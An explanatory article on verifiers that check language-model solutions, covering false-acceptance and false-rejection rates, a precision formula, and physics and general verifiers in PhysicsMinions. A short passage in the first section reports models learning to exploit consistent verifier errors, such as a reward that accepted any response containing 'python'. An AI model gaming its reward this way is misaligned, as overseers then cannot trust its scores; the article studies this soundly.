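# Combining a domain-specific verifier and a general verifier for language-model reasoning

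## What a verifier does and how its mistakes are counted

A verifier is a model or program that examines a proposed solution to a problem and accepts or rejects it, often with reasons. Language models need checking because they write wrong solutions as fluently as right ones. A model can also attempt the same problem a hundred times with modest compute, and if only a few attempts are correct, a verifier is needed to find them. The model that writes the solutions is called the solver, and each solution to be checked is called a candidate.

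Verification is harder in technical subjects because some mistakes take subject knowledge to notice. Any careful reader could catch an algebra slip in a physics solution, but it takes some physics to notice that the solution applies a formula to the wrong kind of quantity. In *PhysicsMinions*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a system for physics olympiad problems that runs a physics verifier and then a general-purpose one. Whether such a pair beats a single verifier depends on which mistakes each one makes, so it helps to start with one verifier checking one candidate solution.

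### From candidate to verdict

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) give a short example in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solver, a version of GPT-4, reasoned that Alice has five choices and Bob has six, which makes 30 ways in all. It then reasoned that the contents match only if the two exchange the same colour, which can happen in five ways, and answered 5/30, or 1/6.

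The mistake is in the last count. Once Alice's ball is in Bob's bag, the bag holds two balls of that colour, and Bob can return either one. There are therefore ten favourable ways, so the answer is 1/3.

The candidate then went to a verifier, a second model that gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these probabilities into one score for the whole solution, but the verifier missed the mistake. The solver got this problem right on only 18.5% of its attempts, so most of its candidates were wrong.

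One use of a verifier's verdicts is to choose among candidate answers, by drawing many, scoring them all and submitting the best. The potential gain is large. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pools the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and calculates that a perfect chooser would solve 98.9% of the tasks. Ordinary language-model judges fall short partly because their scores are so coarse that they tied in 27% of cases.

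A verdict can also guide a revision. The verifier returns a list of the faults it found, called a bug report, and the solver uses it to rewrite the solution. For this purpose the reasons matter at least as much as the verdict. In the example above, a one-line report that Bob has two balls to choose from would be enough for the solver to fix the error, whereas the verdict "wrong" alone would not identify it.

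Finally, a verdict can serve as a training reward. The solver writes a group of candidates for one problem, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards the candidates that scored above the group's average. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name of this method to the Tülu 3 project and its popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model. The verifier's errors do more lasting damage here than in the other two uses, because the model learns to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

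### Four choices in the design of a verifier

People use the word "verifier" for quite different arrangements, which vary in at least four independent design choices.

A verifier can judge the final answer or the steps. Suppose a candidate reaches the correct answer, 1/3, through two errors that cancel. It passes a check of the answer but should fail a check of the steps, because it contains a rigour gap, which is a missing or invalid step in the argument, whether or not the final answer is right. The choice of check therefore changes what "correct" means, and with it every error rate. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about rewards, arguing that if the goal is valid reasoning, a verifier makes a mistake when it rewards a right answer reached through flawed steps.

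Reference-based checking compares the candidate with a known correct answer, while reference-free checking works without one. Anyone with the answer key can reject 1/6 without understanding probability. The comparison can still go wrong, since "1/2" and "0.5" are equal but don't match as text. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of widely used mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. For reference-free checking, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used answer keys to train their verifier, which then judged new solutions without any.

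In self-verification, the same model writes and checks the solution, even if it is prompted to act as a strict examiner when checking. External verification uses another model, a program or a person to check the solution. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared these arrangements across 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that self-verification produced the smallest gains.

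The last choice is between a domain verifier and a general one. A domain verifier applies the rules of one subject, such as units, constants and the range in which a law holds. A general verifier checks completeness, logic and calculation in any subject. The labels describe only what is checked, so one model can serve as both verifiers under two prompts, and a short program that tracks units is also a domain verifier.

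### Two kinds of mistake and one formula

A false acceptance is a wrong candidate that the verifier passes, such as the ball-swap solution. A false rejection is a correct candidate that it fails. The false-acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong candidates that pass, and the false-rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct candidates that fail.

Someone who has just received an accepted answer wants a different number, namely the chance that it's correct. This is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and it depends on a third quantity: *c*, the share of candidates that were correct to begin with. Correct candidates make up a share *c* of the total and the verifier passes 1 − *r* of them, so they contribute *c*(1 − *r*) to the accepted pile. Wrong candidates make up 1 − *c* and the verifier passes *a* of them, which adds (1 − *c*)*a*. Dividing the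 correct part of the pile by the whole pile gives

precision = *c*(1 − *r*) / [*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*].

For example, a verifier with *r* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.3 might receive 1,000 candidates from a set of moderately hard problems (*c* = 0.4) and then 1,000 from a harder set (*c* = 0.1).

| | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted | 380 | 95 |
| Wrong candidates accepted | 180 | 270 |
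| All accepted | 560 | 365 |
| Precision | 68% | 26% |

The verifier is identical in both columns. On the harder problems it simply meets more wrong candidates, and at the same rate it lets more of them through. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as precision minus the solver's own accuracy, and by that measure the verifier adds 28 points on the easier set and 16 on the harder one. (In relative terms it helps more on the harder set, where it multiplies accuracy by 2.6 instead of 1.7. But about three in four of the accepted answers are still wrong.)

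Precision on the harder set depends much more on the false-acceptance rate than on the false-rejection rate. If the verifier stopped rejecting correct candidates altogether, precision would rise only from 26% to 27%. For precision to return to 68%, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 30% to 5%.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this effect in mathematics answers that had passed a verifier. When human experts rechecked the answers, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts the solver had needed before one passed. Language-model judges doing the same recheck underestimated the problem. The same arithmetic applies when the rare thing is a fault. *HALLMARK* (2026), which covers tools that flag invented citations, estimates that if 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool are right.

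Drawing more candidates can't raise the success rate above the verifier's precision. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the chance of submitting a correct answer when a system draws *N* candidates for a problem and picks at random among those that pass. The chance is precision × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*], where *s* is the share of candidates the verifier accepts. For a problem with the numbers in the right-hand column, *s* is 0.365. Ten draws give a success rate just under 26%, and a thousand draws give about the same, although the chance that at least one of the ten is correct is 65%. Lu and colleagues derive the same limit for a system that keeps sampling until a candidate passes. They tested this with 144 pairings of solver and verifier, and the observed gains tracked the predicted ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

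Picking the top-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one makes the ceiling depend on how reliable the highest scores are. They can be more or less reliable than average.

### Why one pair of error rates is not enough

The example above holds *r* and *a* fixed as the problems get harder, so its figure of 26% is probably optimistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions without reference answers, and found that verifiers reject more correct solutions as problems get harder. This is likely because a verifier often works out its own answer for comparison and gets it wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained such a mistake.

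False acceptances depend more on which model wrote the solution. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by a weak solver, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake, since a weak solver's wrong solutions tend to contradict themselves, while a strong solver's follow consistently from an early error. In the formula, *a* rises from 0.32 to 0.83. With *c* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.05, the higher figure gives a precision of 43%, only slightly better than the 40% without a verifier. A stronger solver would also raise *c*, so the real loss is smaller, but error rates measured on one solver don't transfer to another.

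Programs that compare answers by rule mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language model had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. The 30% in the worked example is therefore not exaggerated. Some model judges are exceptions. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, had a false-acceptance rate of only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct responses. *VerifierBench* (2026) asks 19 current models to write programs that check the work of AI agents. All of them were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, and the best accepted about 70% of the valid solutions.

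*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examines 17 cases in which a proof verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed. Manual inspection showed that the verifier was wrong in 13 of them. Ten of these errors were false acceptances of solutions that left out an important step, though their approach was usually workable. The other three were false rejections, two of them because the solution reused an argument by analogy without spelling out the analogy.

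Which mistake is worse depends on how the verifier is used. When a system has to choose one answer to submit, false acceptances limit how accurate it can be. In a revision loop, a false rejection makes the solver revise work that was already correct. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that for scientific problems where valid solutions are rare and human experts will review whatever passes, losing a valid solution is worse than wasting some of an expert's time. The verifier should therefore first keep false rejections low and only then filter out as much as it can.

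In training, the pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent error but not random ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. By contrast, a model trained on simple arithmetic tasks with a verifier that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy instead of 85.6%.

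### From answer scores to bug reports

Modern work on verifiers begins with Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. They used a solver model to generate 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For a new problem, the solver generated 100 candidates and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the solver 30 times larger.

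Cobbe and colleagues also noted that some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and that the training labels counted these as correct. Performance started to fall beyond 400 candidates per problem, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, so they suspected that the verifier relied on fairly crude cues.

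Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Given 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the verifier trained on these labels selected a correct one for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. It did better than both a verifier trained on final answers and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Because the two verifiers were trained on very different data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using their large verifier in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results.

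They also tested the verifiers on 45 questions from recent AP Physics exams (American advanced high-school tests). The step-trained verifier chose the right answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for majority voting and 77.8% for the answer-trained verifier. The answer-trained verifier therefore did worse than majority voting, but by only two questions.

Step-level verifiers have had mixed results since. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that models which score steps generalise poorly beyond GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step. Gupta and Joshi put the label error rate in Lightman and colleagues' dataset at about 20%. Newer step verifiers often write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that solvers trained directly on learned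 step scores can exploit quirks in the scores without reasoning any better. Most open reasoning models now train on programmatic checks instead, which compare a final answer with a key or run code against tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) credits Kamoi and colleagues with an effort to get step labels from formal verification tools instead of human annotators.

The revision loop became prominent with the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) have a model write a solution, try to improve it, and then check it step by step under a prompt that forbids fixing anything. The verifier sorts the problems it finds into two classes. A critical error breaks the argument, so the verifier stops checking the steps that depend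 on it but still checks independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks support, so the verifier assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. The solver receives these findings in a bug report and can dispute individual items by rewriting the passage more clearly. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes the verifier five times.

If the verifier's errors were independent across five passes, a wrong candidate would survive all five with probability 0.3^5, about 0.2%, and a correct one with probability 0.95^5, about 77%. Precision on the harder problems in the table would rise from 26% to 97%. If the verifier instead repeats its first verdict every time, the extra passes have no effect and precision stays at 26%. The second case is a concern because Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems got past at least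 six of eight language-model judges. Huang and Yang use one model as both solver and verifier. They didn't measure its error rates, but they judge from long use that it seldom misses critical errors.

The loop still solved five of the six olympiad problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model. The evaluation project MathArena had scored the same models at 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. The first version, in July 2025, used only Gemini and gave it hints on two problems, but later runs did not need them. MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

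That is good evidence for the loop as a whole but weaker evidence for the verifier, because the loop also gives the model more room to think. Huang and Yang saw solutions improve noticeably in the round before any verification. Two months after the first version, Yu and colleagues adapted its solver prompt for physics and added a verifier with physics-specific checks ahead of the general one.

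## What a physics verifier checks and which errors pass it

In PhysicsMinions, Yu and colleagues use a language model called the Physics-Verifier to work through a short checklist. Its prompt limits it to a quick screen for "basic physics hygiene issues". It reads the problem and the candidate solution, quotes each passage it flags, and returns PASS or FAIL. A failed candidate goes back for revision with a short bug report. The prompt forbids the model to solve the problem or correct the solution.

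That ban probably prevents some of the false rejections that Zhou and colleagues traced to verifiers' own wrong answers. But it also keeps the Physics-Verifier from comparing answers, which is the most direct way to detect a wrong solution.

### The four checks

Two of the checks are coarse, and the model must give a verdict on them before it starts on the two finer ones.

The first coarse check covers conversions between common pairs of units: centimetres and metres, grams and kilograms, electronvolts and joules, Celsius and kelvin, and minutes or hours and seconds. A solution that puts 25 °C into a gas law as 25 K fails this check.

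A correct unit conversion can still cause an error if a formula's constant assumes the original units. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) generates engineering problems from 150 templates that also compute every intermediate value. One problem asks for the viscosity of a gas and supplies a formula whose constant assumes a molar mass in grams and a molecular diameter in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Judging by the numbers in its solution, one model correctly converted the mass to kilograms and the diameter to metres, but used them in the formula without changing the constant. The final division should then have given about 7 × 10¹³ pascal-seconds, which is absurd for a gas, but the solution printed 6.76 × 10⁻⁵. The correct value is 2.14 × 10⁻⁵.

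The printed answer has the right unit and a plausible size, so a quick physics check could easily pass it. A program that recomputed the division flagged the error.

The second coarse check covers constants and given values. If the problem specifies *g* = 10 m/s², the solution should use 10 rather than 9.81. The verifier also checks standard constants such as the electron charge and the speed of light, allowing for rounding. This can catch some errors that a unit check misses. For example, Planck's constant *h* and the reduced constant *ħ* have the same units but differ by a factor of 2π, so a solution that confuses them can pass the unit check with a wrong numerical answer.

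The first of the finer checks compares what the solution assumes with what the problem states, and flags any added assumption that the problem doesn't support. The prompt allows standard simplifications, such as an ideal string, or no friction where the problem doesn't mention any. Telling a harmless simplification from a harmful one takes some knowledge of physics. Ignoring air resistance hardly affects the answer for a heavy swinging rod, but it makes the answer for a parachute wrong.

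The last check is whether the solution uses each quantity in the right context. It should catch a force used in place of an energy, a formula applied to the wrong type of quantity, or a result with incorrect units. Of the four checks, this one depends most on the model's knowledge of physics. The prompt lets a skipped step pass this check if the resulting relation is physically sound.

Yu and colleagues describe an example from the International Physics Olympiad. The candidate solution's formula for a characteristic time had the wrong unit because it used *k* instead of a different quantity, *K*. The Physics-Verifier caught this error, and the system corrected the symbol. The general verifier then found that the derivation mishandled a quantity that changes with time, an error the Physics-Verifier had missed.

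The second error was outside the checklist, which has no item for algebra, signs or missing sub-answers. There is also no measured false-acceptance or false-rejection rate for the four items it does have. Yu and colleagues measured how the whole verifier affected exam scores, and a single worked case can't show how often each check succeeds.

### What dimensional analysis can and cannot see

Checking units is the oldest and most mechanical of these tests, and a simple example shows what it can and cannot catch. A uniform rod of length *L* = 1 m hangs from one end and swings through small angles. The problem asks for its period, the time for one full swing back and forth.

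The period can depend on the rod's mass *m*, its length *L* and the acceleration due to gravity *g*. These have units of kilograms, metres, and metres per second squared. Nothing else in the problem contains kilograms, so the mass has to drop out. The only way to get seconds from the other two is to take the square root of *L*/*g*, which gives

*T* = *C*√(*L*/*g*),

where *C* is a pure number. This is a useful result, since it rules out any answer that contains the mass or has *g* and *L* upside down. But it says nothing about *C*.

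Finding *C* requires mechanics. For any rigid body swinging through small angles, *T* = 2π√(*I*/*mgd*), where *I* is the moment of inertia about the pivot (a measure of how hard the body is to turn) and *d* is the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass. A uniform rod has *I* = *mL*²/3 and *d* = *L*/2, so its period is 2π√(2*L*/(3*g*)), or about 1.64 seconds, and *C* is about 5.13.

Now suppose the solver uses *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), the formula for a simple pendulum (a small weight on a string of negligible mass). The result is 2.01 seconds, which is 22% too long. It passes every unit check because this formula differs from the correct one only in the value of *C*.

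A unit check also misses sign errors. Gravity pulls a displaced hanging rod back towards the vertical. If the solver gets the sign of that pull wrong, the equation describes a rod that moves away from the vertical faster and faster, but each term still has the same units. Nor can a unit check distinguish a sine from a cosine, because neither has units.

Strong models make errors of this kind. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 520 problems, mostly in the physics of solids and liquids, at up to advanced graduate level. One asks for the lifetime of a particle that decays into two identical lighter particles. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both gave the correct formula except that it started with 32π instead of 8π. In its solution, o3 left out a factor of 2 that belongs in the decay amplitude because the two outgoing particles are identical. The decay rate is proportional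 to the square of the amplitude, so the lifetime came out four times too long.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same problem correctly and finished with a unit check. The same check would have approved the answer with 32π.

### Stronger physical tests

Wang and colleagues recommend that models check units, conservation laws, boundary conditions and limiting cases. The other checks can catch errors that a unit check misses, as in the rod example.

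One test is to bound the answer. For any mass distribution along the rod, the ratio *I*/*md* in the period formula equals the average of *r*² divided by the average of *r*, where *r* is the distance of each bit of mass from the pivot. No part of the rod is further away than *L*, so this ratio can't exceed *L*, and it reaches *L* only if all the mass sits at the far end. A real rod must therefore have a shorter period than a simple pendulum of the same length, so 2.01 seconds has to be wrong. A verifier that may not re-solve the problem can use this test because it doesn't require computing the correct answer.

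Conservation of energy gives a second test. A rod released from a small angle *θ* starts with potential energy *mgLθ*²/4. A uniform rod swinging with a period of 2.01 seconds would pass through the lowest point with kinetic energy *mgLθ*²/6, so a third of its energy would have disappeared on the way down, although the problem has no friction. Unlike the bound, this test requires the correct moment of inertia, so it's closer to solving the problem.

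Limiting cases are less helpful here than they might seem. The simple-pendulum formula behaves sensibly as the rod gets very short or gravity gets very weak, and so does the correct one. To separate them, the verifier has to add something to the problem, such as a weight of mass *M* fixed to the free end. The period then becomes

*T* = 2π√[(*m*/3 + *M*)*L* / ((*m*/2 + *M*)*g*)].

When *M* is much larger than *m*, this reduces to the simple pendulum, as it should. When *M* is zero, it gives the uniform rod. The solver's formula is correct for the simple pendulum, but the task was about the uniform rod.

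A symmetry check catches different errors. Pulling the rod to the left instead of the right can't change its period. If a solution includes a correction for larger swings, that correction can therefore include a *θ*² term but not a *θ* term. The simple-pendulum answer passes this test because it contains no angle.

None of these tests appears by name in the Physics-Verifier's prompt. A capable model might still reject the 2.01-second answer under the fourth check because the formula is for a point mass and the problem has a rod. But it would have to recognise the physical situation, and its success would depend on which model does the checking.

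### Correct answers with wrong physics

A solution can also reach 1.64 seconds through incorrect reasoning. Suppose the solver takes the moment of inertia to be 2*mL*²/3, twice the correct value, and puts the centre of mass at the end of the rod, twice its true distance from the pivot. The two factors of 2 cancel in the period formula, leaving the correct expression, 2π√(2*L*/3*g*).

The final answer now passes every test, including the bound, the limiting cases and comparison with an answer key, because the final formula is right. To find the errors, a verifier has to check the intermediate values. It can compare the stated centre of mass with the correct position for a uniform rod, which is the middle, or check whether the two wrong values are consistent with each other. A body's moment of inertia about a pivot is always at least *md*², where *d* is the distance from the pivot to the centre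 of mass. If that distance were *L*, the moment of inertia would be at least *mL*², but the solution gives only two-thirds of that.

A third solution might state the correct formula, insert the numbers and report 1.64 seconds. Nothing in it is false, but it has a rigour gap because it doesn't explain why the formula applies. The Physics-Verifier should pass it, since its prompt allows skipped steps when the relation is sound.

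| Solution | Period | Units | Final answer | What could expose the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-pendulum formula | 2.01 s | Correct | Wrong | Upper bound on the period, or energy conservation |
| Moment of inertia and centre of mass both wrong | 1.64 s | Correct | Correct | Comparing the two intermediate values |
| Correct formula with no derivation | 1.64 s | Correct | Correct | A check for missing steps |

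Gull and colleagues tested whether automatic checks find errors behind correct answers by planting 60 misstated rules in solutions whose final answers were right. Their rule-based checks, which compare values and recompute arithmetic, flagged none. Four language-model judges did better, but each caught at most about a third. These results are some of the most direct evidence of what verifiers miss in technical subjects, because the test measured checking rather than solving.

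In a separate set of 300 responses, experts marked naturally occurring flawed steps inside correct answers. The arithmetic check and a language-model judge together found only 36% of these steps. Of the 15 steps the judge flagged inside correct answers, only seven contained real errors.

Comparing intermediate values with a reference would expose the cancelling mistakes in the rod example, since both values are wrong. ENGTRACE allows this comparison because it computes the intermediate values along with each problem. But a correct solution may use different steps. In one fluid-mechanics problem, a model simplified an expression before inserting numbers, so it never stated two of the three reference values. Its answer was right, and a judge had to rule that the missing values weren't needed. Outside a benchmark, reference values for the steps usually don't exist.

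### How common each kind of error is

A physics verifier is worth more if solvers often make the mistakes it can catch. On current evidence, they rarely make unit errors.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each incorrect solution on CMPhysBench to one or more of eight error categories. Summed over 17 models, unit errors account for 49 of 6,476 labels (0.8%), misuse of a concept or physical model for 3,763 (58%), and mistakes in mathematics or logic for 1,672 (26%). The gap between conceptual and mathematical or logical errors was smaller for o3, one of the strongest models in the comparison, with 147 and 116 labels respectively.

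The distinction between those two large categories is not very reliable. GPT-4o's scores for answers in the same work had a correlation of only 0.56 with human experts' scores. It also labelled o3's error in the particle-decay problem as mathematical, although the missing factor comes from a physical rule about identical particles. The low count for units is probably more reliable, because units are easier to recognise and the count would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

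Unit errors were also rare in engineering when human experts classified the mistakes. Gull and colleagues had three specialists read each of 137 wrong answers from four models, for a total of 411 readings. The specialists attributed the error to units in only one reading, compared with 261 for calculation, 73 for a wrong formula or principle, 37 for a wrong setup or assumption, and 11 for wrong signs or directions. They chose the most fundamental error that applied, so they labeled an error as calculation only when they had found nothing wrong with the setup, formula, units or signs.

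Calculation errors therefore dominate in ENGTRACE and conceptual errors in CMPhysBench. Difficulty is a likely reason for the difference. ENGTRACE has exam-style problems, some of which give the formula. Within ENGTRACE, invented facts, wrong setups and wrong formulas together made up 8% of readings on easy problems but about a third on intermediate and advanced ones.

Unit errors may be scarce partly because of how benchmarks grade answers. ENGTRACE's answer check accepts a number that matches the reference after multiplication by a standard unit factor, such as the factor between metres and millimetres. This prevents unfair rejections, but a solution that failed to convert millimetres to metres might also pass and never reach the specialists. There can't be many such cases, because experts agreed with the check in 160 of 166 readings of answers it had marked correct.

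An older benchmark, *UGPhysics* (2025), has a similar weakness. The first stage of its grading ignores powers of ten in numerical answers, so 55 milliseconds matches 0.055 seconds, but an answer that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 would also match. The benchmark has 5,520 undergraduate problems in English and Chinese, and the best of 31 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, solved 49.8% of them. In the error analysis, o1-mini's main errors were flawed reasoning, lack of knowledge and wrong application. This fits the later finding that units are a minor problem, though it is mainly of historical interest because current models are much stronger.

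The precision formula shows that a perfect unit check would add little. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct and 2% of the wrong ones contain a unit error. A verifier that catches every unit error and rejects no correct candidates still accepts 98% of the wrong ones, so precision rises only from 40% to 40.5%. If instead 58% of the wrong candidates misused a concept and the verifier caught half of those, precision would reach 48%. Most of a physics verifier's value therefore has to come from its checks on assumptions and context, which are also the hardest to carry out.

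### Conceptual errors when the solver has tools

Software is well suited to handling calculation errors. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied which errors remain when models can use it on research-level problems in theoretical physics. In the first of two tracks, Reproduce, models derive 63 published results. In the second, Discover, they work through 43 problems that change an assumption or object from a published paper, so they must decide which of the original arguments still hold. Each problem has several parts, and a part counts as correct only if its conclusions, necessary derivations and conditions are all right.

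Five models attempted the Discover problems twice, once without tools and once with them. For four of the models, the tools were a Python environment with algebra software and the ability to search for and read research papers. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, used its own chat interface. Without tools, GLM-5.2 gave no final answer to six problems. The models answered all the others in both settings, which leaves 209 pairs of answers to compare.

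Across these pairs, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 with tools, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. Zhang and colleagues define a conceptual error as the misuse of an object, assumption or formula. The other two categories are derivation errors, where an inference lacks proof, and incomplete answers, which omit a required result or argument.

Their counts for individual models show that the overall rise in conceptual errors came from GLM-5.2. It made 61 errors on its 37 paired problems in each setting, but its conceptual errors increased from 10 to 23. Conceptual errors fell slightly for the other four models.

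| Type of error | All five models, without tools | All five models, with tools | Excluding GLM-5.2, without tools | Excluding GLM-5.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 | 93 | 43 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 | 60 | 52 |
| Incomplete or unsupported | 74 | 50 | 57 | 37 |
| Derivation | 28 | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 295 | 208 | 234 | 147 |

The main pattern holds without GLM-5.2. Calculation errors fell by more than half and conceptual errors by about an eighth. Zhang and colleagues caution that the tools may not be the only cause, because the two settings also differed in how long the models could reason and how many turns they had.

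A physics verifier could catch some of the conceptual errors. In a Reproduce problem on string theory, Qwen3.7-Max correctly found the vibration frequencies of a string but treated their sum as its energy. The frequencies are measured against an internal time variable that has no units, so the solution equated a pure number with an energy. A verifier that tracked units through the derivation could catch this mistake.

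Other errors cannot be caught by any physical test. DeepSeek v4 Pro's solution to a Discover problem relied on the claim that if each pair of three polynomials shares a root, all three share one. This is false because each pair can share a different root. A general verifier that checks logic is more likely to catch this error. The same is true of a sign error that DeepSeek made in the algebra of rotations, where the result contradicted the definitions in the same solution.

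Discover also shows how a limiting case can mislead a verifier. One problem concerns a matrix whose eigenvalues merge as its parameters change. A certain combination of matrices stays finite when two eigenvalues merge on their own, but the corresponding combination grows without limit when four merge at the same point. A verifier that applied the two-eigenvalue result to the second case would reject a correct solution, so it has to check that the conditions for the limiting case still hold.

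Zhang and colleagues had models solve problems, not check each other's work, so the consequences for verifiers are an inference. Algebra software would probably help a verifier find calculation errors, since recomputing a step is much the same task for a solver and a verifier. The inference is weaker for conceptual errors, because a model might notice a misused formula in someone else's solution even if it would have made the same mistake itself. But if the verifier shares the solver's misunderstanding, software that confirms the algebra will not correct it.

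GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest solver, got 31 parts of the Reproduce problems wrong. Twenty of these were incomplete or unsupported, seven had calculation errors, and four had conceptual errors. GLM-5.2 got 47 parts wrong, of which 29 had calculation errors and only four were incomplete.

DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, gave an incomplete answer to a problem that asked for the same result by two independent routes. It carried out the first, but for the second it only wrote down the starting equation and stated, correctly, that solving it would give the same result. Like the rod solution that gives only the final formula, such an answer contains nothing for the Physics-Verifier's four checks to reject.

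## What a general verifier checks and where it lacks subject knowledge

A solution that passes the Physics-Verifier goes on to the General-Verifier, a language model whose prompt doesn't mention physics. It checks whether the solution does what the problem asked and whether each step follows from the steps before it. It should therefore reject the rod solution that gives only a final formula, and DeepSeek's answer that carries out only one of the two required derivations.

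### The checklist

As with the Physics-Verifier, Yu and colleagues forbid the model to solve the problem or correct the solution. In the coarse checks, the model compares the solution with the problem. It looks for an answer that doesn't match the question, such as a formula where the problem asks for a number, or an answer with a missing part, the wrong symbols, the wrong final unit or the wrong number of significant figures. It also checks that the solution doesn't break off or skip a required part, and that the solver didn't misread the problem, for example by finding a maximum when the problem asks for a minimum.

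In the fine checks, the model goes through the solution step by step. It checks logical consistency by looking for contradictions and invalid inferences. The prompt's example is inferring *A* − *C* > *B* − *D* from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D*. (If *A* = 5, *B* = 4, *C* = 3 and *D* = 1, this would make 2 greater than 3.) The model checks reasoning flow by making sure that the solution applies definitions, theorems and principles correctly and doesn't leave out a critical step. Finally, it checks the arithmetic and algebra.

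If a step is wrong, the model marks the later steps that depend on it as "tainted by prior error" and doesn't check them in detail, but it still checks any independent parts. Huang and Yang's verifier handles critical errors in the same way. This keeps the bug report from listing every consequence of one early mistake, but it can hide a second mistake further along. If a solver gets the rod's moment of inertia wrong and then makes an arithmetic slip in the period, the first report may list only the error in the moment of inertia, leaving the slip to be found in a later round.

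The General-Verifier gives its verdict and list of faults first, followed by the step-by-step log. A model that doesn't reason before responding would therefore give its verdict before checking the steps. This could make the verdict less accurate, since Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *SCI-Verifier* that models of various sizes judged answers more accurately when they reasoned first. The order matters less for a reasoning model, which can check the steps before it starts its visible response.

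Most of this checklist applies equally well to physics, economics or law. The phrase about applying principles correctly is the main part that requires subject knowledge, and the prompt doesn't include those principles or the conditions under which they hold.

### Valid steps from a false premise

A derivation is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. A verifier that only checks whether each step follows will therefore pass a valid derivation from a false premise.

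For example, a problem asks for the speed of an electron that starts at rest and accelerates through 100 kilovolts. The solver sets the kinetic energy equal to the energy gained from the voltage, ½*mv*² = *eV*, and gets *v* = √(2*eV*/*m*). The electron gains 100 keV (thousand electronvolts), and its rest energy *mc*² is 511 keV, so

*v*/*c* = √(2 × 100/511) = 0.626.

The algebra and arithmetic are right, and the answer is a speed, as the problem required. But ½*mv*² holds only for speeds much lower than the speed of light. The relativistic kinetic energy is (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). This gives *γ* = 1 + 100/511 = 1.196 and a speed of 0.548*c*, so the solver's answer is 14% too high.

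The size of the error depends on *x*, the ratio of the kinetic energy to the rest energy. The ratio of the classical speed to the relativistic speed is (1 + *x*)/√(1 + *x*/2). At 7 kilovolts the classical speed is about 1% too high, which is good enough for many purposes. Above 256 kilovolts the classical formula gives a speed faster than light, which most verifiers would detect. At 100 kilovolts the answer is wrong but looks plausible because it is still below the speed of light.

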